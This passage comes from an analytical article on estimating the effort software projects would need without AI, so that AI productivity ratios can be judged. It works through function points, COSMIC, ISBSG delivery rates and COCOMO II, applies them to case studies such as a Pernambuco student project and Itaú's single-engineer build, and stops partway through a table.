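The Pernambuco students published much more detail about their project. Neves and colleagues report that the students spent one academic term on their chat assistant, which also generates guided tours of a codebase and maps how its parts depend on each other. They delivered more than 25 features and 201 automated tests, in about 21,000 lines of code plus 2,000 lines of tests. By their own assessment, AI assisted with about 95% of the code writing but only 20% of the architectural decisions.

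For each phase, the people who built the project recorded what they paid for AI tools, the hours they worked, and an estimate of how long professionals would have needed for the same tasks without AI.

| Phase | Logged hours | Estimated hours without AI | Ratio of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 7.0 | 31 | 4.4 |
| Framing the problem | 11.4 | 136 | 11.9 |
| Designing the solution | 4.2 | 19 | 4.5 |
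| Building and testing | 3.8 | 27 | 7.1 |
| Measurement | 5.8 | 67 | 11.6 |
| Quality and improvements | 3.0 | 49 | 16.3 |
| Total | 35.2 | 329 | 9.3 |

The team reported surprisingly few hours, less than six per student for the whole term, and these figures are self-reported. A one-hour meeting of all six students would take six hours of effort, more than the team logged for the whole building and testing phase.

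The tools cost $69: three months of GitHub Copilot at $19 a month, $12.13 for a service that analyses code repositories, and $0.13 for converting text into a searchable numerical form. The students' 35.2 hours, at the local mid-level wage of $6.67 an hour, add $235, for a total of $304. The team priced the professionals' time at between $3.86 and $10.88 an hour, depending on the seniority each task required. That came to $3,005, giving a cost ratio of 9.9.

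Neves and colleagues had first calculated 19.4, and they traced the difference to two mistakes. They had estimated the coding agent's cost by multiplying its token count by the published price of the model they thought it was using, but the agent ran on a flat subscription, so the number of tokens didn't affect the bill. They had also priced the professionals' hours with national salary surveys weighted towards Brazil's largest cities, where wages were roughly 85% higher than in the region where the students worked. This put the cost without AI at $5,678.

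The paper presents the mistakes together, but correcting one side of the ratio at a time shows that the wages account for nearly all of the change.

| Calculation | Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis | $5,678 | about $293 | 19.4 |
| Correct only the cost with AI | $5,678 | $304 | 18.7 |
| Correct the professionals' wages as well | $3,005 | $304 | 9.9 |
| Use the higher wages on both sides | $5,678 | about $513 | 11.1 |

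The $293 total is inferred from the ratio of 19.4. Replacing it with the corrected $304 lowers the ratio by only 0.7, and correcting the professionals' wages lowers it by another 8.8, to 9.9. The wage mistake had such a large effect because it raised the professionals' cost but not the students'. The first analysis cannot have used the higher wages for the students too, because their 35.2 hours would then have cost about $444, more than its whole total. Using the higher wages for both groups would have given a ratio of about 11, which is still above 9.9 because tool prices don't rise with local wages.

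The token mistake distorted the team's conclusions more. It made problem framing appear to take up 68% of the AI budget, which led the team to infer that the choice of model dominated the economics of AI-assisted development. The billing records removed the basis for that claim. Neves and colleagues recommend checking whether each tool charges a flat fee or by use before trying to reduce its cost.

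A billing record can also understate the cost of repeating a project. The $57 subscription charge equals three months of one licence at $19 a month. If another team needed six licences at that price, its tools would cost about $354, and the cost ratio would fall to 5.1 even if the hours stayed the same.

Neither of the original mistakes affected the ratio of hours, which was 9.3. Reporting hours separately from money would have made the first cost ratio look suspicious, because a cost ratio twice the effort ratio needs an explanation, such as a large difference in wages.

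The estimate of 329 hours is the weakest part of the calculation, because the students made it in hindsight and for a professional level they had not reached. They consider it conservative because it assumes a senior developer who already knows the technology, and they suggest that assuming a mid-level developer would raise the cost ratio to between 13 and 16. But they call the result an "order-of-magnitude signal" from a single case. A formula based on the project's 21,000 lines of code would give a far higher estimate of the hours.

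## Function points as the baseline

Function points measure software by what it does for its users. An analyst can estimate the effort a project would have needed without AI by multiplying the number of function points in the finished system by the hours per point that teams without AI usually needed.

Allan Albrecht of IBM presented the function point method in 1979. Connolley (1990), in *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability*, explains that lines of code were a weak measure of size because people had no agreed rule for which lines to count, and because the same program could have very different counts in two programming languages. Albrecht wanted a measure that did not depend on the technology used, which is also useful when that technology is AI. The invented billing system in the first section had 60% more code when AI wrote it, but it would have the same number of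 function points because it did the same job.

### Counting a system

The usual version of the method is Function Point Analysis, whose rules come from the International Function Point Users Group (IFPUG). Suppose a developer spent 228 hours building an appointment system for a chain of clinics with a coding agent.

The analyst first draws a boundary around the system that leaves out its users and other software. She then counts five kinds of component. Inputs add or change data. Outputs present information that the system has calculated, while inquiries only look information up. Internal files are groups of related data that the system maintains, and external files are groups that it reads but another system maintains. A "file" here need not be a single file on disk.

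Next she grades each component as simple, average or complex, according to how many data fields and groups of data it involves. For instance, a report that takes ten fields from two groups of data is average. The grade determines how many points the component is worth.

| Component | Example | Count | Points each (simple / average / complex) | Total at average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Booking an appointment | 10 | 3 / 4 / 6 | 40 |
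| Outputs | An invoice with a calculated total | 6 | 4 / 5 / 7 | 30 |
| Inquiries | Looking up a patient's address | 5 | 3 / 4 / 6 | 20 |
| Internal files | Patient records | 6 | 7 / 10 / 15 | 60 |
| External files | An insurer's price list | 2 | 5 / 7 / 10 | 14 |
| Total | | 29 | | 164 |

The system would have 121 points if every component were simple and 242 if every component were complex. The count also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the analyst treats the booking website and the patient database as two systems, the data passing between them adds points, although the clinics get nothing extra.

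Some versions of the method then adjust the total. The analyst scores 14 characteristics of the system, such as its transaction rate and how easy it is to install, from 0 to 5:

adjustment factor = 0.65 + 0.01 × sum of the 14 scores

The factor can range from 0.65 to 1.35, so it could lower the 164 points to 107 or raise them to 221. The international standard for Function Point Analysis omits this adjustment. An analyst can use adjusted or unadjusted points, provided the delivery rate comes from past projects measured the same way.

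The last step converts points to effort:

hours without AI = function points × delivery rate

person-months = hours / 152

The *delivery rate* is the number of hours that past projects took per function point. Three illustrative rates give very different results for the appointment system.

| Hours per point | Hours without AI | Person-months | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 820 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
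| 10 | 1,640 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 3,280 | 21.6 | 14.4 |

### How COSMIC counting differs

COSMIC, a newer method, has no weights or adjustment factor. Nearly 40 people from eight countries helped design it, according to *Function Points COSMIC Field Trial*, and they published version 2.0 in November 1999 after reviewing the existing methods.

A COSMIC analyst counts data movements, each worth one point. An entry brings a group of data into the software, an exit sends one out, a read retrieves one from storage and a write saves one there. Booking an appointment in the clinic system might count as five points: the system accepts the request (an entry), looks up the patient and the doctor's calendar (two reads), saves the appointment (a write) and displays a confirmation (an exit).

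IFPUG's rules treat the booking as a single input worth at most six points, however much it does. If it also had to check the patient's insurance, reserve a room and order equipment, the COSMIC count would keep rising. COSMIC therefore distinguishes better between large functions and very large ones. It also suits software that stores little data, such as programs that control equipment, because it gives no separate points for files.

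The two kinds of point are not interchangeable, so an analyst who counts a system in COSMIC points needs a delivery rate in hours per COSMIC point.

### Published delivery rates

The main public source of delivery rates is the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), a non-profit organisation founded in 1997. Companies and software-measurement groups send it the size, effort and other details of their projects. ISBSG's *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Projects* (2026) recommends giving delivery rates in hours per function point because the inverse, points per hour, produces awkwardly small decimals.

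*Risky Business* (Brown and Cincotta, 2024) examines how much these rates vary. It uses 1,675 projects from a repository of 10,600 dating from 1989 to 2020, selected because they had good-quality data, IFPUG counts and effort figures for the same set of activities. The median project took about 11 hours per function point. The fastest took about half an hour and the slowest more than 320 hours.

They then divided the projects into three groups by size and fitted several statistical distributions to each. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of extreme values on one side, fitted best for all three groups. Converting their curves to hours per point gives these ranges.

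| Size of project | Number of projects | Median hours per point | Middle 80% of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 70 points | 567 | 11.7 | 3.8 to 35.8 |
| 71 to 115 points | 549 | 12.5 | 4.8 to 32.7 |
| More than 115 points | 559 | 10.3 | 4.3 to 24.7 |

The appointment system belongs in the last group. At the median rate, it would have taken about 1,690 hours without AI, a ratio of 7.4. Across the middle 80% of rates, the estimate runs from about 710 to 4,050 hours, and the ratio from 3.1 to 17.8. About a third of past projects were slow enough to put the ratio at 10 or more. Reporting only the 7.4 hides most of this uncertainty. Brown and Cincotta note that estimators often vary a delivery rate by just 10% in each direction, which hides nearly as much.

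The AI-assisted project took 228 hours, or 1.4 hours per function point. In the same data, between 11 and 16 of the 559 larger projects were at least that fast, and all of them date from before modern coding agents. So a very fast project is not proof of a large gain from AI, because it may have had an exceptional developer or unusually easy functions.

An analyst can narrow the range by choosing past projects that resemble the new one, for example in team size. In ISBSG's *The impact of team size and software size on project delivery rate* (2010), projects of up to 200 points with no more than four people took 6.7 fewer hours per point than the overall average, while projects of 201 to 400 points with more than nine people took 5.3 more hours per point than that average. If the overall average were 20 hours per point, using the small-team figure for the appointment system would lower its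 ratio from 14.4 to 9.6. The right team size to match depends on who would have built the system without AI, since a lone developer with an agent may have replaced another lone developer or a team of ten.

The hours with and without AI also need to cover the same activities. Brown and Cincotta include design, building, testing and implementation, but leave out planning and specification. If 40 of the developer's 228 hours went on planning and specification, the comparable figure is 188 hours, and the median ratio rises from 7.4 to 9.0. The alternative is to add an estimate of planning and specification time to the hours without AI.

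Different collections of projects have different medians. Brown and Cincotta quote a figure of 9.55 points per person-month for a 350-point project, published by QSM, a company that sells estimation software. At 152 hours a month, that is 15.9 hours per point, which would raise the appointment system's ratio to 11.4. Individual projects also vary widely. In QSM's *Average Project Performance*, the smallest quarter of 550 business projects had a median effort of 960 hours, but the middle half of that group ranged from 432 to 2,349 hours. Some of this variation is due to differences in project size within the group.

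An analyst could easily pick whichever source gives the more impressive ratio, so it is better to choose one before seeing the result.

Delivery rates can also serve as a rough check on other estimates, such as the Pernambuco students' 329 hours. If each of their 25 or more features counts as at least one separate function, worth at least three points, the system has at least 75 points. At the median rate for that size, it would have taken about 940 hours, and the ratio would be 27 instead of 9.3. Even the fast end of the middle 80% of rates gives 360 hours. The students may have underestimated the work, as they suspected, or they may have listed several variations of one function as separate features, in which case 75 points is too many.

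### How reliable the numbers are

Two people counting function points for the same system often get different totals, and early estimates of how much they differ were mixed. Connolley cites a textbook by Dreger that, without giving a source, put the error at 10% for existing systems and 15% to 20% for planned ones. In an exercise from the early 1980s, about 20 people counted points from the same requirements document, and their results were within 30% of the average.

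In 1990, Low and Jeffery compared function point counts by professional developers in Australia and found differences of up to about 30% within an organisation. Kemerer (1993), in *Reliability of Function Points Measurement, A Field Experiment*, had pairs of people count real business applications under the same rules, and their totals differed by roughly 10% on average. An analyst can perhaps expect something closer to the lower figure when trained people count a finished system, since they can check what it does instead of interpreting a plan.

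At 10 hours per point, a 10% error in the count puts the appointment system's ratio between 6.5 and 7.9, and a 30% error puts it between 5.0 and 9.4. Both ranges are much narrower than the range that results from not knowing the delivery rate.

Simpler rules could make counts more consistent, but de Freitas, Fantinato and colleagues warn in *Improving Reproducibility whilst Maintaining Accuracy in Function Point Analysis* that existing proposals oversimplify the standard rules and threaten accuracy. The lost accuracy may not matter much for estimating effort. One simplified version, Simple Function Points, drops the grading and gives every input, output or inquiry 4.6 points and every file 7. The appointment system would have about 153 points, only 7% fewer than with grading. ISBSG lists a 2025 study of its data that challenges the belief that the detailed method predicts effort better on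 complex projects.

Language models may reduce the work of counting. In *LLM-Based Automation of COSMIC Functional Size Measurement From Use Cases*, De Vito, Ferrucci and colleagues (2025) tested a tool on 123 descriptions of how people would use seven systems. They compared its counts with those of two certified professionals and judged it highly effective. Seven professional counters then assessed the tool, which cut manual measuring time by 60% to 80%. But in Swandari's (2026) thesis on hospital software, *Analisis Produktivitas Programer Berdasarkan COSMIC Function Point dari Pengaruh Keahlian*, AI-assisted counting reached only 60% agreement on the core COSMIC components. A person should therefore check the count, particularly when the result will support a claim about AI.

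A consistent count is useful only if it predicts effort. Albrecht and Gaffney found in 1983 that function points closely tracked the hours spent on 24 IBM projects, with an average error under about a third. But the projects they studied came from the organisation where Albrecht had developed the method.

In 1987 Kemerer tested four estimation models on 15 other projects. Connolley gives the average error of each model, the gap between estimated and actual effort as a percentage of actual effort. The error was 103% for Albrecht's function-point model, 85% for another model based on functions, and 581% to 772% for two models that used lines of code.

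An average error of 103% must include some large overestimates, because an estimate can't be more than 100% too low. Overestimating the unaided effort exaggerates the gain from AI. If the estimate is 103% too high, a true ratio of 5 will look like a ratio of about 10.

Kemerer's results also suggest that the error came from applying IBM's hours per point to other projects. Function points were still related to effort, accounting for about 55% of its variation when he fitted a line to his own 15 projects. A team that has counted several of its own past projects should be able to estimate effort more accurately than one that borrows an industry rate.

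Even that is not foolproof. Connolley describes a study by Behrens of 24 projects in which average effort fell from 18.3 hours per function point in 1980 to 9.4 in 1981. A simple comparison of the two years suggests that productivity nearly doubled. But when Behrens compared each year's actual costs with estimated ones, he found a reduction of only 26%, equivalent to a productivity ratio of about 1.35. If a coding agent had been introduced between those two years, anyone relying on the simple comparison would have credited it with much more than the improvement Behrens found.

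### What the count leaves out

A function point count depends on the number of things the software does and the data they involve, but not on how hard they are to program. Suppose the clinics want the appointment system to find the best weekly schedule for 50 doctors, subject to hundreds of rules about rooms, shifts and qualifications. The schedule counts as one output, worth at most seven points. At 10 hours per point, it would add at most 70 hours to the estimate, though a specialist might need months to write the code that produces it. The estimate, and therefore the ratio, would be too low.

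COSMIC doesn't solve this problem, since it counts the data going into and out of a calculation and not the calculation itself. ISBSG reports that a COSMIC task force is working on rules for algorithms and AI functions, but the task force says that "a considerable amount of new, highly specialized knowledge must be developed" first. Until then, ISBSG advises teams to count what an AI function does for its user, such as classifying a document. That gives the function a size, but there is no reason to think an ordinary delivery rate will convert that size into the right number of hours. This is a particular problem for projects like the Pernambuco chat assistant, which used AI both to write the software and to perform some of the software's functions.

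Quality has no effect on the count either. An invoice function is worth the same number of points whether or not it calculates tax correctly. If an AI-assisted team delivers a prototype and the past projects delivered fully tested products, the delivery rate includes work that the new team hasn't done. Suppose 30% of the effort on those projects went into testing and security work that hasn't been done on the appointment system. The comparable effort without AI would fall from 1,640 hours to 1,148, and the ratio from 7.2 to 5.0.

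Function points also leave out most non-functional requirements, such as speed, security and the ability to serve many users at once. The adjustment factor allows for them only roughly. IFPUG has a separate measure called SNAP, the Software Non-functional Assessment Process, but ISBSG says on its website that the collection of historical SNAP data should start now. An analyst can therefore measure non-functional size but will struggle to convert it reliably into hours. A project that only makes existing software run faster may add no function points, in which case its estimated effort without AI would be zero.

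Function points make it easy to separate essential features from optional ones. The count lists every function, so the team can mark those it would not have built by hand. Suppose two of the appointment system's outputs and three of its inquiries exist only because the agent made them easy to add. At average weights, they are worth 22 points. Without AI, the team would have built 142 points of software, which would have taken 1,420 hours at 10 hours per point. The saving is then 1,192 hours instead of 1,412. Lines of code are much harder to divide this way because features share so much code.

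### Function points in studies of AI-assisted work

A company can measure its own output per hour before and after it adopts AI instead of borrowing a delivery rate, but counting thousands of changes takes a lot of work. In *Measuring AI Impact on Software Engineering Productivity and Quality*, Bağrıyanık and Ersoy (2025) combine COSMIC counts with statistical sampling to reduce this work. They developed the method in the research and development department of Wingie Enuygun Group, a Turkish travel company, in response to claims of "10x productivity gains", which they considered potentially misleading without a standard way to check them. They present their preliminary findings as evidence that the method can track productivity and quality consistently at every level of an organisation.

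A small sample can be enough to test a claim of a tenfold gain. In an invented example, a company counts the function points in 100 randomly chosen changes from before it adopted AI and 100 from afterwards. The changes average four points, with a standard deviation of four. The company already knows how many changes it made and how many hours it spent in each period. If output per hour appears to have doubled, the 95% range for the true ratio is about 1.5 to 2.6. That rules out a tenfold gain, but the company would need a much larger sample to tell a 10% gain from no gain.

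Besides sampling error, there are risks that random sampling doesn't correct for. Developers may choose different work once they have AI, or the company may hire better people in the same year. Repairs and internal improvements take time but often add few or no points, so a team that spends a quarter on maintenance will look unproductive.

In February 2026 ISBSG published a comparison of the same kind across companies, using projects in its repository from before and after the adoption of AI tools. Averaging over many projects reduces the effect of the wide spread in delivery rates. With the spread that Brown and Cincotta found, chance could still move the estimated ratio by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction if each group had 30 larger projects, and by a factor of about 1.1 if each had 300. But the companies that adopted AI and reported their projects may differ from the earlier ones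 in other ways.

Benchmarks will also become harder to use as more of the projects in them involve AI. Chen (2026), in *Lecture 12* of a university course on software economics, argues that function points still measure a system's scope correctly but that the conversion from points to effort needs recalibrating. Recalibrating would help a manager predict how long the next AI-assisted project will take, but it would be a mistake when estimating effort without AI. If AI has already reduced the benchmark from 10 hours per point to 5, the appointment system's ratio falls from 7.2 to 3.6, even though the developer's work hasn't changed. The analyst needs a rate from projects that did not use AI, and these will increasingly be old projects, built with older programming languages and tools.

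## Baselines computed from lines of code

Counting function points takes a trained person hours or days, while a free program can count a project's lines of code in seconds. Several formulas estimate effort from that count. The best known is COCOMO II, the successor to the Constructive Cost Model that Barry Boehm published in 1981.

### The COCOMO II formula

The manual from the USC Center for Software Engineering gives the formula as:

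person-months = 2.94 × size^E × effort multipliers

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × sum of the scale factors

Size is in thousands of lines of code. Five scale factors describe the project as a whole, such as the team's familiarity with this kind of software. Another 17 ratings, called effort multipliers, cover the product, the hardware, the staff and the working conditions. A nominal, or middle, rating multiplies effort by 1. For programmer ability, the multiplier is 0.76 for those in the top tenth and 1.34 for those near the bottom.

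With nominal ratings throughout, the scale factors add up to 18.97 and E is 1.0997, so doubling the number of lines multiplies the effort by about 2.14. (The manual's 587 person-months for 100,000 lines, quoted in the first section, uses an exponent of 1.15 for a large project. The nominal exponent gives about 465.)

Boehm's group chose the constants to fit 161 projects. With every rating filled in, the formula came within 30% of the actual effort on three-quarters of them, but this is a lenient test because the constants were fitted to the same projects. In *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016), Menzies, Yang and colleagues, including Boehm, applied the same constants to projects from 1970 to 2010 and found that no newer method did better. They date the calibration projects to 1995–2000.

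That result is for estimates that use all the ratings. Estimates from line counts alone were poorer, probably because larger projects don't always take more effort. In the same paper, one NASA project with 23,000 lines took 492 person-months, while another with 105,000 lines took 320. The manual also advises users to replace the 2.94 with a constant fitted to at least five of their own projects, which is impossible for someone with only one repository.

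### Price tags from code-counting tools

Some line counters, such as SLOCCount and the newer scc, also estimate development cost. Simon Willison revived SLOCCount, which dates from 2001. It estimated that 13,490 lines of his code would take 3.07 person-years and cost $415,101 to develop.

Both tools' figures match the original COCOMO formula for "organic" projects, which has no ratings for the team or the product. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026), which applies this formula to malicious software, gives its constants:

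person-months = 2.4 × size^1.05

*Sloc Cloc and Code* (Boyter, 2026) applies scc, a tool Boyter wrote, to a C compiler that Anthropic's agents had written for just under $20,000 in AI fees. The tool estimated that the compiler would have cost $5.85 million and taken about 520 person-months to develop. About $530,000 of that estimate came from 14,489 lines of Markdown, a format mostly used for documentation.

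Estimating the effort a project would have needed without AI requires a formula based on human labour, so Boyter's objection that COCOMO is "totally inadequate for what LLMs can do" does not rule it out for this purpose. The problem is that the tools estimate effort from the line count alone.

Pelykh (2026) reports a typical comparison in *53K Lines, 28 Days, $1,600*. He built a tool for the banking service Qonto in 28 days and spent $1,597 on AI usage. The COCOMO estimate from scc for the tool's 52,713 lines of code was $1.92 million, about 1,200 times as much. Pelykh rejects that ratio because COCOMO estimates are for a team, including its meetings and coordination. He thinks the same work by an expert working alone would have cost $150,000 to $200,000, about 100 times what he spent on AI.

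Even this ratio leaves out the cost of his own time. If he worked on the project full time for a month, at the monthly cost of $11,260 implied by scc's figures, the cost with AI would be about $12,900 and the ratio would be between 12 and 16.

### Two baselines for the Pernambuco project

Neves and colleagues did not use COCOMO II, but anyone can apply it to the 21,000 lines they reported. With nominal ratings, the calculation is:

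2.94 × 21^1.0997 ≈ 84 person-months ≈ 12,700 hours

The baseline computed from lines of code is 39 times the students' own estimate of 329 hours. Dividing by the 35.2 hours the students logged gives a ratio of about 360 for the lines-of-code baseline and about 9 for the students' estimate. The rough function-point check in the previous section falls between the two baselines.

| Baseline | Hours without AI | Lines per hour | Efficiency ratio |
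|---|---|---|---|
| Students' estimate | 329 | 64 | 9.3 |
| COCOMO II, most favourable ratings | 406 | 52 | 11.5 |
| 75 function points at the median rate | 940 | 22 | 27 |
| Original COCOMO formula, as in scc | 8,920 | 2.4 | 253 |
| COCOMO II, nominal ratings | 12,700 | 1.7 | 361 |

If the analysts and programmers were all in the top tenth, COCOMO II would still give about 6,900 hours. The second row sets all 22 ratings to whatever reduces effort most, which means an outstanding team writing very simple software whose failure would hardly matter. No real project is like that, and the result is still higher than the students' estimate.

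Both 329 and 12,700 are estimates. The students guessed afterward how fast professionals would have been. The formula gives the effort that typical projects of the 1990s needed for the same number of lines, and those projects probably differed from a student chat assistant in more than their tools. COCOMO II's figure covers project management, documentation and testing up to formal acceptance, and the students may have done much less of each in a one-term course project. They also used a program that counts physical lines, while COCOMO II counts logical statements, so a statement spread over four lines should count once.

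Both figures also look doubtful. At 64 finished lines an hour, including design and testing, the professionals would have been very fast. At 1.7 lines an hour, the assistant's code would have taken one person seven years. The true figure may well be somewhere in between, but the ratio could then still be 20 or 200.

### How AI-written code inflates its own baseline

A baseline computed from lines of code lets the AI tool being tested affect its own score. If a coding agent uses more lines than a person would for the same function, the estimate of unaided effort goes up even though users get nothing extra. A developer could improve her efficiency ratio by asking the agent for longer code. The malware study found a similar effect in heavily obfuscated programs, whose extra lines inflated the effort estimates.

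In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). The estimate comes from only ten developers, and Kwa calls it "sketchy". Applying these factors to the Pernambuco project shows how much they could matter.

| Lines with AI per line without | Lines without AI | COCOMO II hours | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
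| 1 | 21,000 | 12,700 | 361 |
| 1.22 | 17,200 | 10,200 | 290 |
| 1.83 | 11,500 | 6,500 | 186 |
| 2.57 | 8,200 | 4,500 | 128 |

Wordiness could therefore account for a factor of nearly 3, but not 39. The formula would agree with the students only if the AI wrote about 28 lines for every line a person would write.

The trial's range is wide, its AI models are old, and some of the extra lines may have been useful. Newer studies compare agents' changes with those of the developers who solved the same problems. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. The Pernambuco project's 21,000 lines exclude tests, so the second figure applies, and extra lines at that rate would inflate the baseline by about 10%.

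However, a median can fail to reflect a minority of very long changes, and a project's total depends on the average. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) measured length in characters and left out newly added files. For every model, more than 15% of the successful changes were over 1.5 times as long as the human version, and newer models tended to exceed the human length by more on average.

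These are mostly repairs to existing programs, which leave less room for padding than a new system does. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tracks code as agents repeatedly extend it. The verbosity score rose by 0.0144 per checkpoint in the agents' code, compared with 0.0022 in human repositories. The checkpoints may not represent equal amounts of work, so the difference is only weak evidence that verbosity builds up over a long project.

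By contrast, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-generated code had roughly half as many lines as human code, probably because the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. A line count would then give a lower baseline, but for a less complete product. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests by Claude and Devin changed more lines than human ones, and those by Copilot changed fewer, though developers may give these agents different work. Because the results are so mixed, no single correction factor will suit every project. An analyst could instead have developers rewrite a sample of the AI-written functions by hand and compare the lengths.

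COCOMO II's counting rules exclude lines produced by source code generators and count the operator's instructions instead, because the aim is "to measure the amount of intellectual work put into program development". Read strictly, the rules would also exclude most AI-written code, so the formula would estimate the effort of directing the AI rather than the effort the project would have needed without AI.

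The manual also describes a project from a 1991 study in which a tool automatically translated 80% of an old COBOL system. The work took 35 person-months, while COCOMO had estimated 152. The manual treats the difference as a sign that the model needed refining, and gives translated code a separate rate of 2,400 statements per person-month. The same difference could have been presented as a 4.3-fold productivity gain from the tool.

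An estimate can start from function points so that verbose AI-written code doesn't inflate it. The COCOMO II manual converts function points to lines of code using averages published in 1996, such as 53 lines per point for Java. The 164-point appointment system from the previous section would then count as 8,700 lines, regardless of how many the agent wrote. COCOMO II would estimate about 4,800 hours for it, which is still almost three times the 1,640 hours given by a delivery rate of 10 hours per point, because the two methods assume different rates of work.

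### A baseline computed from reading speed

In *From Code to Requirements*, the lines belonged to software that already existed, so the AI could not inflate the count. A team at the IT company Cognizant used seven agents to work out the business rules in 18 services, spread over 39 code repositories, and write them up as requirements documents. The team reports a cost reduction of more than 98%. Its baseline is a model of how long people would have taken to read the code and write the same documents:

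base hours = lines of code / 100 × 1.8

total hours = base hours + 18% for analysis + 13% for synthesis

The model uses a reading speed of 100 lines an hour for a developer. A multiplier of 1.8 adds the time of a business analyst, a test engineer and a domain expert. Small repositories get a minimum of 12 hours for analysis and 8 for synthesis. The total for the whole programme is 34,981 hours, or about $2.03 million at $58 an hour. These figures imply that the code had about 1.5 million lines.

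The result is proportional to each assumption.

| Assumptions | Approximate hours without AI |
|---|---|
| As published | 35,000 |
| Developers read 200 lines an hour | 17,500 |
| One developer does all the work | 19,400 |
| No extra time for analysis and synthesis | 26,700 |
| All three changes | 7,400 |

The reading speed has the least support. The paper bases it on studies in which understanding code took up 52% to 70% of maintenance effort, but that share is not enough to calculate how many lines a person reads in an hour. The model also assumes that people would read every line, but a team without AI might have interviewed the system's users and read only the parts that mattered.

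The paper's complexity index is a weighted sum of the number of classes, the number of methods, and the lines of production and test code. It is not a function point count, although the paper suggests one by attributing its baseline partly to "IFPUG complexity models". Splitting one class into two would raise the index without changing anything for users. The index does not appear in the equations for hours, so removing it would leave the figure of 34,981 unchanged.

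Even a baseline of 7,400 hours would preserve the 98% saving if the only human work with AI were the 18 hours of review that the paper allows. Those 18 hours amount to one hour per service, or about half a minute for each of the 115 business rules in an average service. Set-up is a much larger omission. The paper gives its length as three weeks in one place and about three months in another, and doesn't give the number of people involved. Set-up would have to take less than about 680 hours of human work for the saving to stay above 98%.

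The paper's figures for manual work also conflict. Its introduction gives an average of 117 hours per service, or 2,106 hours for all 18, while the programme total implies 1,943 hours per service. Which figure is used matters more than any of the modelling assumptions above.

| Human work with AI | Ratio using 34,981 hours | Ratio using 2,106 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review only (18 hours) | 1,943 | 117 |
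| Review and one person's set-up for three months (474 hours) | 74 | 4.4 |
| Review and five people's set-up for three months (2,298 hours) | 15 | 0.9 |

Set-up would matter less if the team used the system on many more services. The authors call their saving an order-of-magnitude indication, not a controlled measurement, but their two figures for manual work differ by more than an order of magnitude.

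## Comparison with an earlier project

Formulas and industry averages describe software teams in general. A company with good records of its own work can instead use a *comparison project*, an earlier project built without AI, and take its recorded hours as an estimate of the effort the new project would have needed without AI. Recorded hours have a clear advantage over a formula because people actually worked them, but they come from different software, often built by a different team.

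The two projects are rarely the same size, so the analyst usually scales the old hours:

unaided effort = hours on earlier project × size of new project / size of earlier project

Project size can be measured in function points or in a unit the company defines itself. Scaling by size corrects only for differences in the amount of software.

### What has to match

Suppose a library service spent 1,200 hours on a system for managing loans. Some years later, a developer rebuilds it with a coding agent in 100 hours. The ratio of the two times is 12, but the original team did several things that the developer did not have to do.

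| Hours to compare (invented example) | Earlier project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the record | 1,200 | 12 |
| Without 400 hours of finding out what librarians needed | 800 | 8 |
| Also without 200 hours on a login module that the new system reuses | 600 | 6 |
| Also without 120 hours of security testing that the new system hasn't had | 480 | 4.8 |

The largest correction is for the work of finding out what the system should do. The original team interviewed librarians and built screens that it threw away because nobody liked them. Someone rebuilding the system can skip most of that work because the old program shows most of what the new one should do, and an agent can run both and revise the new one until their outputs agree. A developer without AI could also have used the old program this way, so the right baseline is the effort of rebuilding the system by hand, not the effort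 of creating it the first time. Fujitsu's single change request probably had a similar advantage, because correct answers for it already existed.

The mismatch can also make the gain from AI look smaller than it is. If the team has to work out the new project's requirements from scratch, but the comparison project was the fifth of its kind, the ratio will be too low.

Skill and domain knowledge are harder to subtract because timesheets don't record them. A developer who wrote the first loans system already knows why overdue fines work differently for schools, so she would probably rebuild it faster even without AI. If a developer more skilled than the original team does the rebuild, part of the ratio reflects that skill. An analyst can reduce both problems by choosing a comparison project from the same team and business area, but the team has usually gained experience in between.

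As with delivery rates, the analyst should choose the earlier projects before seeing the new project's hours, for example by always using the last three of the same type.

### One engineer at Itaú

One of the more detailed comparisons of this kind comes from Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. *One Developer Is All You Need*, published in May 2026, describes how one staff engineer built a digital signature service for people without an account at the bank. The bank had planned for four engineers to do the work in six sprints (working periods) of three weeks each. The engineer finished in three sprints, in August and September 2025, and the service went into production in October.

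The engineer had eight years of professional experience, including four with the bank's systems. One AI agent turned business needs into user stories, short descriptions of what a user should be able to do. The coding agent Devin, which had access to all nine of the project's code repositories, then drafted detailed specifications. For business rules and anything users would see, the engineer worked with GitHub Copilot and reviewed each piece of code. He left routine work, such as infrastructure and message queues, to Devin, which ran on its own.

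The work produced five features, made up of 25 user stories. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code at first review without structural changes, all 113 integration tests passed, and later checks found one defect, an accessibility bug. The bank required the tests to pass before a feature could go live, so the perfect pass rate reflects that rule more than the quality of the code.

The bank compared the project with earlier ones using Business Complexity Points, a measure of size from the consultancy CI&T. An AI scoring tool assigns the points based on each story's description.

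| | Sprint 1 | Sprint 2 | Sprint 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User stories | 7 | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| Complexity points | 79 | 377 | 434 | 890 |
| Points per engineer-hour | 0.59 | 2.79 | 3.21 | 2.20 |
| Hours per point | 1.71 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Dividing the points by the points per hour gives about 405 hours of work, or 135 in every sprint. Such regular hours suggest that the figures came from a standard 45-hour week rather than a daily time log.

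### Five ratios from one project

The paper reports that effort per point fell from 8.93 hours on the squad's earlier projects to 2.2 hours, "a 51% reduction". But a fall from 8.93 to 2.2 is a 75% reduction, and a 51% reduction from 8.93 would leave 4.4 hours per point. The paper's other figures give still more ratios.

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reduction of 51% | 1 / 0.49 | 2.0 |
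| Hours per point, as stated in the comparison | 8.93 / 2.2 | 4.1 |
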